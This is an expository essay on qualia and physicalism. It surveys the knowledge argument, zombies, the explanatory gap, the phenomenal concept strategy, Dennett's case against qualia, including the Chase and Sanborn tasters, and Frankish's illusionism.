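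Tartaglia (2013), in *Conceptualizing physical consciousness*, stresses how much Place and Smart denied. They identified experiences with brain processes but did not identify felt qualities with anything. Place called phenomenal properties "mythological", and Smart designed his paraphrase of experience reports to avoid them.

Smart's main reason for the theory was simplicity. He thought no experiment could decide between it and the view that experiences are non-physical by-products of the brain. He compared that view with the theory of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. Gosse's theory is consistent with all the evidence but leaves a huge number of facts unexplained.

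### The paraphrase without green surfaces

Place and Smart explain the after-image by comparing it with the experience of seeing something that really is green. If eliminativists about colour are right, nobody has ever seen such a thing, so Place and Smart are comparing the after-image with an event that never happens.

Smart could answer with his own account of colour. He suggested that to call something red is roughly to say that a normal perceiver would not easily pick it out of a heap of geranium petals but would pick it out of a heap of lettuce leaves. On this account, colours are powers to affect how people sort things. Because the account does not mention how things look, it avoids the circularity that Boghossian and Velleman found in some dispositional theories.

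An eliminativist who thinks that real greenness would have to be more than this can still use an amended paraphrase. The person with the after-image reports that something is going on which is like what goes on when they look at lettuce in daylight. This can be true whether lettuce is green or only looks green, so the paraphrase doesn't require anything to be green. But it is no longer about greenness. The same report could be true for two people even if lettuce looked to one of them the way tomatoes look to the other. Smart has to say either that this would be a difference between their brain processes, which the paraphrase leaves open, or that there could be no such difference.

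The laser-produced colour olo is a stricter test, because no ordinary object causes the experience of it. The subjects could still say that it was like looking at blue-green light, only more saturated, and this report can be true even if nothing is olo. But the subjects can also tell how the new experience differs from the familiar one, not just that the two are alike. Smart's opponents will say that the subjects can tell this because each experience has a felt quality. Smart can reply that the brain detects differences between its own processes without the subjects knowing what those processes are.

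### Mary

Philosophers have given three well-known arguments that a physical account of experience leaves something out. None of them requires a green or red object in the mind, so Place's diagnosis doesn't refute them.

Frank Jackson published the first in 1982, and the University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009) reproduces three of his versions. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned everything physical there is to know about colour vision, down to how light from the sky leads someone to utter the words "the sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees something red. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* sets it out, the argument is roughly this:

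1. If physicalism is true, Mary knows everything about human colour vision before she leaves the room.
2. When she leaves, she learns what it is like to see colours.
3. What she learns includes truths that she did not know before.
4. So she did not know everything, and physicalism is false.

Nearly everyone thinks Mary would be affected by seeing her first tomato, but physicalists usually dispute whether she would learn a new truth. She might instead gain an ability, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

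### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is physically exactly like a conscious person, and behaves and speaks in the same way, but has no phenomenal character in its experience. David Chalmers, the Australian philosopher who made zombies famous, doesn't think that any exist. His argument needs only their possibility. Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, gives a simple version, in which P is the complete physical description of the world and Q is a truth about phenomenal character, such as that someone is having an experience with a certain feel:

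1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If Q is in fact true, and P could have been true without it, physicalism is false.
4. Q is true.
5. So physicalism is false.

The third premise follows from physicalism. If everything is physical, the physical facts determine all the others, as the positions of all the bricks in a wall determine its height. The second premise is much more doubtful, because people can conceive of many things that are impossible. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen.

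### The explanatory gap

The American philosopher Saul Kripke had argued that pain differs from such cases. People who think they are imagining heat without moving molecules are really imagining something else that feels hot. But we can't explain away the idea of pain without a brain process in this way, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, thought Kripke was wrong to conclude that pain isn't physical, and drew a weaker conclusion about explanation. C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, stand in here for whatever the right physical story turns out to be:

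1. Our ordinary concept of heat is a concept of what heat does, such as making mercury expand.
2. The motion of molecules explains how all of this happens, so nothing about heat is left to explain.
3. Our concept of pain covers what pain does, such as making people avoid damage, but also how pain feels.
4. The firing of C-fibres explains what pain does, but nothing about it explains why pain feels this way and not some other way.
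5. So the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres leaves a gap in explanation, even if it is true.

Levine considers the reply that explanation has to stop somewhere. Physicists accept the strength of gravity as a brute fact, and the link between pain and C-fibres might be another. He finds the suggestion about pain odd because consciousness arises only in highly organised systems, and a physicalist should expect brute facts to concern the simplest things.

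The gap also makes it hard to know which identity is true. Aliens might behave as if they were in pain but have a hydraulic nervous system with D-valves in place of C-fibres. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens feel no pain, or it might be either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves, in which case they can feel it. Levine could not think of any evidence that would decide between these identities. His 1983 argument does not show that physicalism is false, but he later became more doubtful of physicalism. Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* reports that he has moved towards strong emergentism, the view that consciousness is something basic that appears only in complex systems.

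### Representational replies

Jackson changed his mind about Mary, and by 2003 he was an intentionalist who held that what it is like to see red depends on what the experience represents and on the role it plays in the mind. In the passages in the University at Buffalo collection, he attributes the appeal of his old argument to confusing properties that experience represents with properties that something has. When Mary sees a tomato, her experience represents redness. If she supposes that the experience itself has a special red quality, she will wrongly think she has discovered a new feature of the world.

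Jackson thinks the change is in Mary's own state. Visual experience represents colour, shape, place and movement all at once, and nobody can separate the colour from the shape. Mary has never represented red in this rich and immediate way. On his later view, knowing what this is like means being able to recognise, remember and imagine the state. He also came to think that someone could in principle work out the redness of red from the physical facts. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he compares this with working out how things move from where they are at each moment. Whether we can do this depends on what motion is in our world, and he thinks the same holds for qualia.

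On this reply, a quality can appear in experience without belonging to anything. Experience still has phenomenal character, but this consists in representing things in a certain way, which brains can plausibly do. Thermostats also represent temperature, so Jackson's list is meant to distinguish seeing red from simpler kinds of representation. Critics can imagine a zombie that represents colours just as richly and immediately as we do, and Jackson would have to deny that such a zombie is possible.

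### How two concepts can pick out one property

Other physicalists accept that Mary learns something, that zombies are conceivable and that the gap in explanation will never close. They explain all three by the way people think about experience. The American philosopher Brian Loar proposed this explanation in 1990, and Papineau and Balog have developed versions of it. Philosophers call it the phenomenal concept strategy. A phenomenal concept is one that a person uses to think about an experience in terms of what it is like.

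Defenders of the strategy have to answer Black's objection. If "pain" and "firing of C-fibres" pick out the same property, it seems they must do so through two further properties, and the one through which "pain" picks it out will be a feel that physics leaves out. Loar denied that a phenomenal concept picks out its property through any further property. He thought there could be two independent "direct grasps" of one essence.

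An example from Ned Block shows that two concepts can differ without two properties to explain the difference. Someone hears of the pianist Paderewski on two occasions and wrongly concludes that two men have that name. Later, this person forgets everything that seemed to distinguish them, but still has two concepts of the one man, like two files with the same contents.

Balog, in *Illusionism's discontent*, adds an account of how phenomenal concepts work. On this account, when someone feels giddy, attends to the feeling and thinks about it, the feeling is part of the thought and helps to determine what the thought is about. Similarly, a word in quotation marks is part of the expression that refers to it. Some thoughts about pain don't include the feeling, as when a patient tells the dentist "I am not in pain."

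If Balog is right, a scientist's concept of a brain state and the same scientist's concept of giddiness could pick out one state and seem to have nothing to do with each other. The first describes structure and causes. The second contains the giddiness and says nothing about either. The strategy answers the three arguments as follows:

- Mary already knew about the property in neural terms. On her release she gains a second concept of it, which she could not have formed without seeing red.
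- Zombies are conceivable only because the two concepts are so isolated from each other, which gives no reason to think that zombies are possible.
- The gap lies between the concepts, and people would feel it whether or not physicalism was true.

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) posed a dilemma for physicalists who say that people have concepts with some special feature. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate of our world without these concepts, physics doesn't explain them. If we can't, zombies have them too, so they don't explain what is distinctive about our situation.

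Balog replies that the claim about concepts can be stated in neural terms or in terms of experience. Physics explains the neural version, but that version does not explain why people are puzzled. The experiential version explains the puzzlement, but nobody could derive it from physics. A physicalist can accept both results if the two versions state the same fact. Anyone who insists that they must state different facts is assuming that whatever is conceivable is possible, which is the premise in dispute. Balog concludes that the debate is at a stalemate, because each side can defend its view if it keeps one core assumption.

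The strategy therefore defends physicalism but doesn't support it, so support has to come from elsewhere, for example from causal closure. Explaining why the gap exists also doesn't settle whether Levine's aliens, which have D-valves, feel pain.

Tartaglia presses harder on Block's example. Someone who has two concepts of Paderewski has made a mistake, and will merge the concepts on discovering it. But people who become convinced that pain is a brain state go on thinking of it in two ways. Tartaglia argues that their phenomenal concept misrepresents the brain state:

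1. According to these physicalists, pain is the firing of C-fibres.
2. They also hold that pain is the same thing as the way pain appears to the person who has it.
3. So the firing of C-fibres must be, in its essence, a way of appearing to someone.
4. But a scientist could say completely what the firing of C-fibres is without mentioning how it appears to anyone.

Tartaglia concludes that physicalists should reject the second claim and, with it, phenomenal concepts. One answer, suggested by Balog's reply to Chalmers, is that the scientist's description does mention the appearance, but in neural terms. This answer is consistent, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that a description with no apparent connection to how pain feels has left nothing out.

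### Whether the middle position is stable

Physicalists who keep phenomenal properties usually hold that introspection misleads people about them. They say that these properties seem private, intrinsic and impossible to put into words but are none of these things. This is weak illusionism. Frankish thinks it is unstable. His argument doesn't depend on the separate claim that beliefs about qualia are untrustworthy because of what causes them:

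1. Weak illusionists say that phenomenal properties are real but not private, intrinsic or ineffable.
2. They must mean more than that experiences have quasi-phenomenal properties, which are physical properties that introspection misrepresents as phenomenal. Strong illusionists agree that experiences have those.
3. So a phenomenal property must have some truly qualitative aspect, beyond its tendency to make people think that it has one.
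4. Once privacy, intrinsicality and ineffability are gone, there is nothing left for this aspect to be.
5. So weak illusionists must either take back the features that made qualia hard to explain or become strong illusionists.

In *Quining diet qualia*, Frankish (2012) calls the watered-down properties "diet qualia" and argues that the idea of them has no content of its own. He compares the weak illusionist to someone who says that people can move objects with their minds but means only that they can create the illusion of doing so.

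Frankish thinks that physicalists' explanations support his view. Some theorists say, for example, that an experience has phenomenal character when another part of the mind perceives it. He accepts that a creature with such inner perception might judge that its experiences had an intrinsic quality, but he objects that this explains only the judgement, not the quality they had promised to explain.

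Balog's account of phenomenal concepts answers the fourth step. Frankish treats the concept of a feel as if it were a list of features, so that removing them leaves the concept empty. On Balog's account, the concept gets its meaning from the experience it contains. Someone who gives up the belief that giddiness is private still grasps what giddiness is like by being giddy. Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* similarly gives a definition that relies on examples and doesn't mention privacy.

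Frankish responds to views of this kind by arguing that if a phenomenal concept merely pointed to something that people notice in themselves, like Smart's "something going on", nobody would find it hard to believe that the something was physical. People do find it hard, so he concludes that the concept must present its object as a feel, and that physicalists still have to explain how a feel can be physical. Balog promises only to explain why no such explanation will ever satisfy us. Frankish concedes that physicalists can maintain their position this way, but says that others may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality".

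Balog also attacks the reasons for illusionism. Illusionists can keep the first three premises of the zombie argument, add that physicalism is true, and conclude that there are no truths about phenomenal character. Balog finds it strange that they would rather give up consciousness than the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible.

Balog also accuses Frankish of inconsistency. Frankish says that people who knew everything about our sensory states and our introspective access to them could not clearly imagine a creature that had both but lacked an inner life like ours. Balog argues that if this is right, zombies are inconceivable, which removes a main reason for thinking that qualia can't be physical. Frankish can answer that by "inner life" he means a kind of self-awareness that creates the illusion of qualia, not qualia themselves, but Balog thinks this changes the subject.

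Frankish's charge is strong against physicalists who claim to have explained phenomenal character by what experiences represent or do. Against Balog, it shows only that her view leaves its central identity unexplained. Balog must also rely on introspection to show that a feel exists at all, which is where illusionists distrust it. Accepting the charge doesn't require accepting physicalism. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees with Frankish that the middle position fails but rejects physicalism.

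### Adding qualia to nature

Some philosophers who want to keep both qualia and science conclude that the physical account of nature is incomplete. Chalmers holds that phenomenal properties are as basic as mass or charge and that laws of nature connect them with physical processes. He calls this view naturalistic dualism because phenomenal properties, as he describes them, belong to nature and obey laws. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, describe his comparison with James Clerk Maxwell, who added electromagnetic properties after finding that those in Newton's mechanics were not enough.

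Smart had answered this comparison decades earlier. He expected physicists to discover new basic laws, but only about simple things such as particles. A law that linked a feel to a particular arrangement of billions of neurons would be unlike anything else in science. Causal closure poses a larger problem because it may leave basic phenomenal properties with no effect on what anyone does or says.

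Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, tries to avoid this problem. Its defenders observe that physics describes what matter does, not what it is in itself. For example, physics describes an electron's charge only by how it makes the electron attract and repel other things. They propose that something must have these powers, and that its intrinsic nature is phenomenal or provides the ingredients of phenomenal character. Qualia would then be part of what makes physical causes work, so they could affect the brain without adding to or replacing its physical causes.

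This view assumes that a great deal of nature is hidden. Frankish complains that the version on which basic matter is phenomenal puts phenomenal properties throughout the universe to give them effects in human brains. It is also unclear how the natures of countless particles could add up to one person's experience of green, so a gap in explanation remains. Even if the powers of matter need an intrinsic basis, a naturalist can ask why we should think that basis is at all like what people find in introspection.

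DeBrota and List think that Chalmers and the physicalists share a mistaken assumption. Both take reality to be one coherent world made up of facts that hold outright, and not merely relative to someone. DeBrota and List call this objectivism. Their argument against it begins with facts that hold from one person's point of view. While List is writing, it is a fact for him that "I am seeing a beige computer screen". The fact that Christian List is seeing one is different, they say, because that is a fact for everybody. The argument then runs:

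1. For each conscious person there are first-personal facts of this kind.
2. There is more than one conscious person.
3. If such facts hold outright, those of different people conflict. "I am seeing a beige screen" and "I am not seeing a beige screen" can't both hold in one coherent world.
4. So objectivism is false.

They describe three ways of giving up objectivism, each with drawbacks. We could say that first-personal facts hold only relative to a person. But the fact that a screen is beige relative to List's point of view is a fact for everybody, so the first-personal fact has disappeared. We could accept that reality is one world made of fragments that contradict each other, but we would then have to rebuild much of logic and probability theory. Or we could say that there are as many worlds as there are conscious subjects, and that the objective world is only what these have in common.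 List prefers the last option, though the paper does not argue for it conclusively. They think that quantum mechanics gives similar reasons to doubt objectivism, which would make the drawbacks of giving it up easier to accept.

Most philosophers reject the first premise. They say that List's sentence and the sentence about Christian List express one fact in two ways, just as defenders of the phenomenal concept strategy say about pain and C-fibres. The premise also concerns whose experience it is more than what the experience is like. Someone could accept that "I am Christian" states a special kind of fact and still need a reason to believe in qualia, because that sentence doesn't mention any felt quality.

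## Dennett's case that there are no qualia

Many physicalists try to explain qualia in physical terms. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) argues that this concedes too much and that they should have asked "What qualia?" instead. The title comes from a satirical dictionary, which defines "to quine" as to deny firmly that something real or important exists. Dennett says he is serious in denying that qualia exist.

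Dennett accepts that people have conscious experiences and that these have properties. He thinks that whenever something seems one way rather than another to a person, some property of what is happening in that person makes this true. He denies only that any such property is special in the ways that people think qualia are.

### The definition under attack

Dennett imagines a machine that tastes wine. A winemaker pours a sample into a funnel, and the machine prints a chemical analysis and some remarks about a velvety Pinot. It might be more accurate and consistent than any human taster. People who think it would still lack something that humans have when they taste wine, however good it became, believe in qualia in the sense that Dennett attacks. He finds four features in the traditional idea:

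- Qualia are ineffable. Nobody can tell another person exactly how a wine tastes to them.
- They are intrinsic. The taste is what it is regardless of its relations to anything else, including the drinker's reaction.
- They are private. No test of behaviour or the brain could show whether two people's qualia are alike.
- They are directly apprehensible. People are aware of their own qualia without having to infer them from anything.

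Below, "qualia" means properties that have all four features, except in replies that rely on a milder definition. Other accounts of Dennett's target add that qualia are non-physical and that nobody can be wrong about them, but his list includes neither. The argument has this form:

1. If there are qualia, they are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible.
2. No property of experience has all four features.
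3. So there are no qualia.

To support the second premise, Dennett needs to show only that nothing in experience has all four properties. He offers fifteen thought experiments, which he calls "intuition pumps", rather than a formal proof, and hopes they will shift the burden of proof to people who believe in qualia. He also wants to show that the everyday idea behind the definition is too confused to be worth repairing. Similarly, biologists could use "élan vital", the old term for a supposed life force, as a name for DNA, but this would only mislead people.

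### An inverted spectrum between two people

John Locke raised the possibility of an inverted spectrum in 1690. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a version in which ripe tomatoes give someone the sort of experience that cucumbers give other people, and vice versa. This person learned to call tomatoes "red" like everyone else, so conversation will never reveal the difference.

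Dennett asks whether technology could reveal differences between people's qualia. Suppose a cable feeds your visual experience into my brain. With my eyes closed, I correctly report what you are looking at, except that the sky looks yellow to me and the grass looks red. A technician then turns the plug upside down, and I report a blue sky and green grass. Nothing shows which way round the plug should go. Engineers could calibrate the machine only by making our reports agree, but our reports already agreed before the machine was built, so their agreement wouldn't show that our qualia match.

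This doesn't yet threaten qualia, since privacy is one of their supposed features. Wittgenstein compared private sensations to a beetle in a box that only the box's owner can look into. The word "beetle" could have a use even if people's boxes held different things or nothing at all. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, insists that his own box contains a beetle, even if he sometimes misremembers it and even if Dennett's box is empty. Dennett's next thought experiments concern how well people know what is in their own box.

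### Inversion by surgery

In a later version of the story, both experiences occur in one person. Someone wakes up to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow, though nobody else has noticed a change. It seems that this person can simply tell that their qualia have changed. Dennett points out that a malicious surgeon could produce the same surprise in two ways:

- Invert the signals early on, for example in the optic nerve. The person's qualia change.
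- Leave those pathways alone and invert the links to memory. The qualia stay the same, but the person compares them wrongly with how things used to look.

The person would be equally astonished after either operation and couldn't tell from the experience which one had taken place. Memory now has the role that the cable had in comparing two people. So people can't tell by introspection whether their own qualia have changed, which is surprising if they are directly aware of those qualia. The story assumes that both operations are possible and feel the same. According to de Léon's *The Qualities of Qualia* (1997), this is hard to judge without knowing how the brain compares colours with remembered ones.

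### Chase and Sanborn

Dennett's best-known example avoids surgery. Chase and Sanborn are tasters at Maxwell House, where they make sure that the coffee always tastes the same. Both loved it when they arrived, and six years later neither likes it. Chase says that it tastes just as it did but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says that his standards are the same but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or his brain, so the coffee no longer tastes the way it used to. Either man could be wrong about himself, which leaves three hypotheses about each:

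- The taste changed, and his standard of judgement did not. Sanborn believes this about himself.
- The standard changed, and the taste did not. Chase believes this about himself.
- Both changed to some extent.

Each man can tell by introspection that he used to enjoy the coffee and now doesn't. He can't tell why, because the answer depends on his memory of coffee he drank six years ago. Sanborn may be like an adult who goes back to a childhood classroom and finds the desks smaller than he remembered, because his standard for what counts as large changed as he grew.

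Other people can gather better evidence. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he tasted a few minutes earlier, his claim about the last six years deserves little trust. If he does well in blind tastings and knows a lot about styles of coffee, his story becomes more credible. A fault early in the nerve pathways from Sanborn's tongue would support his account. Dennett accepts that such findings could favour one extreme hypothesis over the other. He doubts that they could settle the mixed cases, because behaviour reveals only the combined effect of taste and standard, just as a total of ten doesn't reveal whether someone added nine and one or five and five.

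He thinks brain evidence also has a deeper limit. Suppose a surgeon rewires Chase's taste nerves so that sugar tastes salty. Chase gradually adapts until everything he says and does is normal again. Physiologists then discover that his brain adapted by changing the step at which it compares present tastes with remembered ones. Two accounts fit this discovery:

- Qualia arise before the comparison. Chase's are still abnormal, but his altered memories keep him from noticing.
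- Qualia arise after the comparison. The change has restored them to normal.

Even a complete description of the nerve processes would not show at which point qualia arise. Asking Chase would not help, because the physiologists were trying to check his opinion. They could define "qualia" as some property they can detect, but Chase might object that he meant something else.

De Léon finds the idea that qualia arise after the comparison very odd. He imagines a juggler with 28 balls that differ only in colour. If the colour the juggler experiences results from comparing a ball with a memory, it is unclear which of the 28 remembered colours his brain would use, and the balls might seem to change colour in mid-air. This is a problem for the view that the brain compares each ball with memories of particular balls. But a brain could instead apply one learned correction to all colours at once, as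 a camera does, and then the juggler would notice nothing strange. De Léon admits that Dennett might be able to adjust his account.

### Why either answer undermines the definition

Dennett thinks that Chase has to decide whether "that taste" includes his reaction to the coffee.

If Chase isn't directly aware of whether the taste has stayed the same, then without tests his opinion is no better than his guess about whether he has a fever. He would have to consult experts about his own qualia, so qualia would not be directly apprehensible in the way people supposed.

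Alternatively, the taste might include the reaction. Chase's wife takes this view when she tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. Dennett's experienced beer drinker agrees, arguing that nobody could like the taste of a first sip, so beer must taste different to people who have learned to enjoy it. On this view, a taste consists partly in a relation to what the person likes, so it isn't intrinsic.

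De Léon, following the philosopher William Seager, replies that years of drinking might *cause* the taste of beer to change without the drinker's attitude being part of that taste, just as hammering changes the shape of a metal sheet without the shape being a relation to the hammer. This is a good reply to the beer drinker example, but it keeps the taste separate from the reaction, so Chase still needs tests to find out whether the coffee tastes as it did. Dennett's argument then depends on how much people are supposed to know directly about their experiences.

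Dennett suspects that most people have never decided what they mean by a taste. He imagines being offered a pill that will make him like cauliflower, which he hates, while leaving its taste exactly the same. He isn't sure that the offer makes sense, and he thinks he still wouldn't know after taking the pill. He also mentions people who adapted within days to spectacles that turned everything upside down. We could ask whether their visual field had turned the right way up again or the rest of their mind had adjusted to an upside-down one. Dennett thinks it would be naive to insist that one answer must be right, and he sees no reason to treat tastes differently.

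### Knowing how the coffee tastes now

De Léon's main reply is that direct apprehension was never supposed to cover comparisons over time. Chase may be wrong about whether the taste has changed, but he is still directly aware of how the coffee tastes to him now. Similarly, someone who misremembers yesterday's headache can still be sure about the one they have today.

Dennett had often heard this reply. He sees little point in claiming such knowledge if it doesn't help Chase find out whether he is in Sanborn's position, and he compares the claim to Wittgenstein's example of a man who says he knows how tall he is and tries to prove it by laying his hand on top of his head. But knowledge of present experience isn't always this empty. Someone who looks at a turquoise sample beside a brown one can tell that they look different without relying on a memory from six years ago. Dennett could say that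 this judgement is also just a reaction, but nothing in the story of the tasters shows that it is.

A believer in qualia can also concede more than de Léon does. *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997) describes a view on which people have felt qualities, possibly physical ones, but can misjudge how things seem to them. Psychologists have looked for such mistakes in experiments, but evidence of them would not refute this view. Someone who holds it has to say what the felt quality is, apart from everything the person who has it can notice, judge or do.

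In *Living on the Edge* (1993), a reply to critics, Dennett tries to show that nothing would be left. He discusses blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess better than chance about what is there. The philosopher Charles Siewert imagined someone with blindsight who has sudden, accurate hunches that there is an X in the blind area. The hunches have no visual quality, and it seems that they could become richer until the person could detect things as well as anyone who sees. Dennett answers that the hunches seem non-visual only because they have so little content. He imagines a person who insists that they are blind but has a hunch that a crumpled piece of paper on the floor looks like a sleeping kitten from this angle, that the sun is glinting off its edges and that it is exactly the colour of the bedspread. Dennett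 would suspect this person of being confused about the word "visual".

The example makes it harder to be confident that felt quality could disappear while everything else stayed the same. Dennett doesn't consider the example conclusive, and a physicalist about qualia can accept the result. If felt quality is physical and tied to what the person can discriminate, it is unsurprising that one can't disappear without the other.

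### The charge of verificationism

Verificationism is the view that a claim is meaningful only if some observation could count for or against it. De Léon thinks Dennett relies on a version of this when he dismisses differences between qualia that nobody could detect. There may be a fact about whether Chase's qualia changed even if neither Chase nor any scientist could discover it.

Dennett answered in 1993 with a story about three horses. Able leads at one pole, Baker at the next and Charlie at the one after, and eventually they slow down and go back to the stable. A friend asks who won. None of them did, because there was no finish line, and nobody needs verificationism to see this. Dennett thinks it is a mistake of the same kind to ask whether a change in the brain came before or after conscious experience, because there is no point in the brain at which experience begins.

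This is a better argument than the one his critics attribute to him, but it needs evidence that the brain has no such line. The story of Chase's rewired nerves shows only that physiologists might be unable to find one. Seager also asked how Dennett could tell whether there is conscious experience or only a continual formation of false memories of it. Dennett accepts that he can't, and says that there only seems to be a difference because of bad concepts. Someone who thinks they are in pain now will find that much harder to accept than a race without a winner.

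### A milder definition

Many realists say they never believed in properties with Dennett's four features. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, for example, defined qualia as the qualitative or phenomenal features that make experiences feel alike or different. Dennett asks what "phenomenal" means. Some of his visual experiences tend to make him think of going to bed, and he can notice this by introspection, but it is unclear whether that tendency counts as phenomenal. He suspects that people who try to explain the word will fall back on the four features.

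De Léon answers that Dennett gives no general reason why every definition must have this result. De Léon thinks the basic idea is only that there are ways things seem to us, and that philosophers added the four features later. That idea is close to the broad sense of "qualia" that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses in its 2026 entry.

Dennett thinks medical cases show that even the basic idea of qualia is confused. One patient saw colours normally on the right but only shades of grey on the left. Another could sort colours perfectly but couldn't match them to their spoken names, and was unaware of any problem. Dennett found that philosophers had strong and conflicting opinions about the qualia of such patients. De Léon compares these cases to a department store on fire, where nobody would expect customers to behave as they do on an ordinary Monday. He is right that a concept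 can be useful even if people don't know how to apply it in abnormal cases. But anyone who wants to use qualia in science has to say which of a patient's abilities are evidence of qualia, and the milder definition doesn't help with that.

### Why qualia seem ineffable

Dennett also explains why qualia seem to have the features on his list. He recalls that spies would tear a Jell-O box in two so that two strangers could each carry half. The torn edge is so irregular that the only practical way to describe its shape is to say that it fits the other half. Dennett thinks that a person hearing an osprey for the first time is in a similar position. Their nervous system responds to a complicated pattern in the sound, which they can describe only as the one they just heard. The experience is ineffable in practice, and private only in the sense that other people's nervous systems may respond a little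 differently.

He adds that training can reveal parts in an experience that seemed simple. The open low string of a guitar sounds like a single note. If the player touches the string lightly at the octave and plucks it, a higher note sounds alone. When the player plucks the open string again, they can clearly hear the higher note within the sound.

Seager's counterexample to this account is a flash of light that astronauts sometimes see when a particle strikes a few receptors in the eye. The flash carries hardly any information, but Seager thinks its quality is just as hard to convey as any other. Dennett's second explanation fits this case better. People can recognise a state of their own without knowing how, and then they have nothing more to say about it. De Léon's remaining worry is that a blind person could learn very little about red from descriptions. This is close to the argument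 about Mary, which Dennett's account of ineffability does not answer by itself.

### The "raw-experience dogma"

*The raw-experience dogma* (2012), a post on the online rationality forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion, but it mainly attacks the evidence for qualia, whereas Dennett mainly attacks the concept. The post accepts that people strongly believe in raw experience but argues that nobody can check the belief. Someone who thinks the Müller-Lyer lines are unequal can measure them, but nobody can measure qualia. The post concludes that the belief deserves no confidence, a position it calls "qualia nihilism". People with blindsight perceive more than they believe they do, and the post treats believers in qualia as the reverse case, because they perceive less than they believe they do.

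This argument relies on the principle that a belief deserves no confidence if nobody could test it empirically. That principle is too strong, because nobody could test it empirically either, so by its own standard it deserves no confidence. A more modest principle, that a strong feeling of certainty is weak evidence, is reasonable but does not establish that there are no qualia.

*The raw-experience dogma* also argues from language. We describe experiences with words for their usual causes, as when we call an experience "red", and the author thinks the simplest explanation is that raw experience has no properties to describe. Commenters objected that "pain" is not a word for the cause of a pain. They also objected that if there could be no language for private things, as the author holds, we would lack words for raw experience even if it existed, so the lack of words is no evidence against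 it. Another commenter complained that the post doesn't explain why so many people come to believe in qualia and describe them so similarly, a question that illusionists treat as their main research problem.

A further comment under the post sets out a choice for naturalists. Physics describes particles and fields that have no colours, either singly or in combination, yet when someone experiences blue, the commenter says, something is blue. Naturalists can then do one of three things:

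- Accept both physical and experienced properties, which is property dualism.
- Say that only the physical properties exist, which is eliminativism.
- Give experienced qualities a role in physics, so that some of the things physicists describe mathematically are in fact qualia.

The commenter thinks most materialists are property dualists without noticing it. These materialists say that only atoms exist and then talk about how it feels to be a certain arrangement of atoms, although no such feeling appears in physics.

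Someone who talks this way owes an explanation, but the list of options depends on the Phenomenal Principle, the claim that something is blue whenever someone experiences blue. The list leaves out intentionalists, who reject that principle, and physicalists like Balog, who hold that the feeling is itself a brain state.

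## How illusionism explains why qualia seem to exist

"Qualia" here has the broad sense of phenomenal properties, whether physical or not. Someone who denies that qualia exist still has to explain why so many people believe in them. Dennett's analogy of the torn Jell-O box shows why an experience might be hard to describe, but not why it seems to have a felt quality at all. Frankish calls the problem of explaining this appearance the illusion problem.

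### Three responses to an anomaly

Frankish introduces illusionism by asking how scientists should respond if some people seemed to have psychokinesis, the power to move objects by thought alone. They could do one of three things:

- Accept that the power is real and revise physics to include psychic forces.
- Accept that the power is real but explain it by a known force, such as electromagnetism.
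- Conclude that nobody has the power, and find out how the trick works.

Dualists respond to phenomenal properties in the first way, most physicalists in the second and illusionists in the third. Illusionists agree with dualists that phenomenal properties would not fit into current physics, but they think this is a reason to doubt the properties rather than the physics. Frankish borrows a joke from the magician James Randi, who said that if Uri Geller performed his feats by divine means, he was doing it the hard way. Frankish thinks that actually giving experiences qualia would likewise be the hard way for nature to make them seem to have qualia.

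Illusionists only have to find the quasi-phenomenal property that people mistake for a felt quality, whereas physicalists who believe in qualia have to find a property of the brain that *is* one. Quasi-phenomenal greenness, for example, is whatever physical property of an experience normally leads the person to represent the experience as phenomenally green. It may be a complicated mixture of properties that no neuroscientist would otherwise group together.

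Illusionists cannot explain why an experience seems to have a feel by saying that the person's awareness of it has a feel, because that would bring phenomenal properties back in. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, therefore defines the illusion by its effects. Being under the illusion of introspecting something means reacting as if one really were introspecting it, which includes being disposed to believe that it is real. Some critics object that an illusion would itself be an experience with a feel, but this definition does not assume so.

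### From an apple to a judgement

On the version of illusionism that Frankish prefers, a person who looks at a green apple goes through the following stages:

1. Light from the apple enters the eye. The apple and the light are real, and whether the apple is green depends on which theory of colour is right.
2. Nerve cells respond, which produces a sensory state that represents the apple's colour, shape and position. This is a real state of the brain.
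3. The sensory state changes the person's attention, expectations, motivation and emotions. The person may expect a sour taste, for instance, or want to pick the apple up. These reactions are real too.
4. Other systems in the brain monitor the reactions and produce a simplified model of them. The model is real, but it represents a simple felt quality that does not exist.
5. The person judges that seeing the apple has this quality. The judgement is a real event with real effects, but it is false.

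Frankish suspects that such models evolved because they are useful to social creatures that can reflect on their lives. People who can recognise how something affects them can seek it out, avoid it or tell others about it without knowing which nerve cells are involved. Dennett compares the result to the icons on a computer screen. Dragging a picture of a document into a picture of a folder is a good way to organise data, although there are no little folders inside the machine.

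Having a green after-image may involve two misrepresentations. The sensory state represents a green patch where there is none, and the introspective model represents the experience as having a felt quality that it lacks. Seeing a green leaf may involve only the second. So a theory that explains after-images without positing anything green in the mind doesn't yet explain why experiences seem to have qualia.

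Frankish, following Dennett, denies that the illusion requires a spectator in the head. If nobody inside the head has to look at the sensory state for the person to see an apple, nobody has to look at the model either. Many unintelligent systems in the brain react to the model, and the whole person is subject to the illusion.

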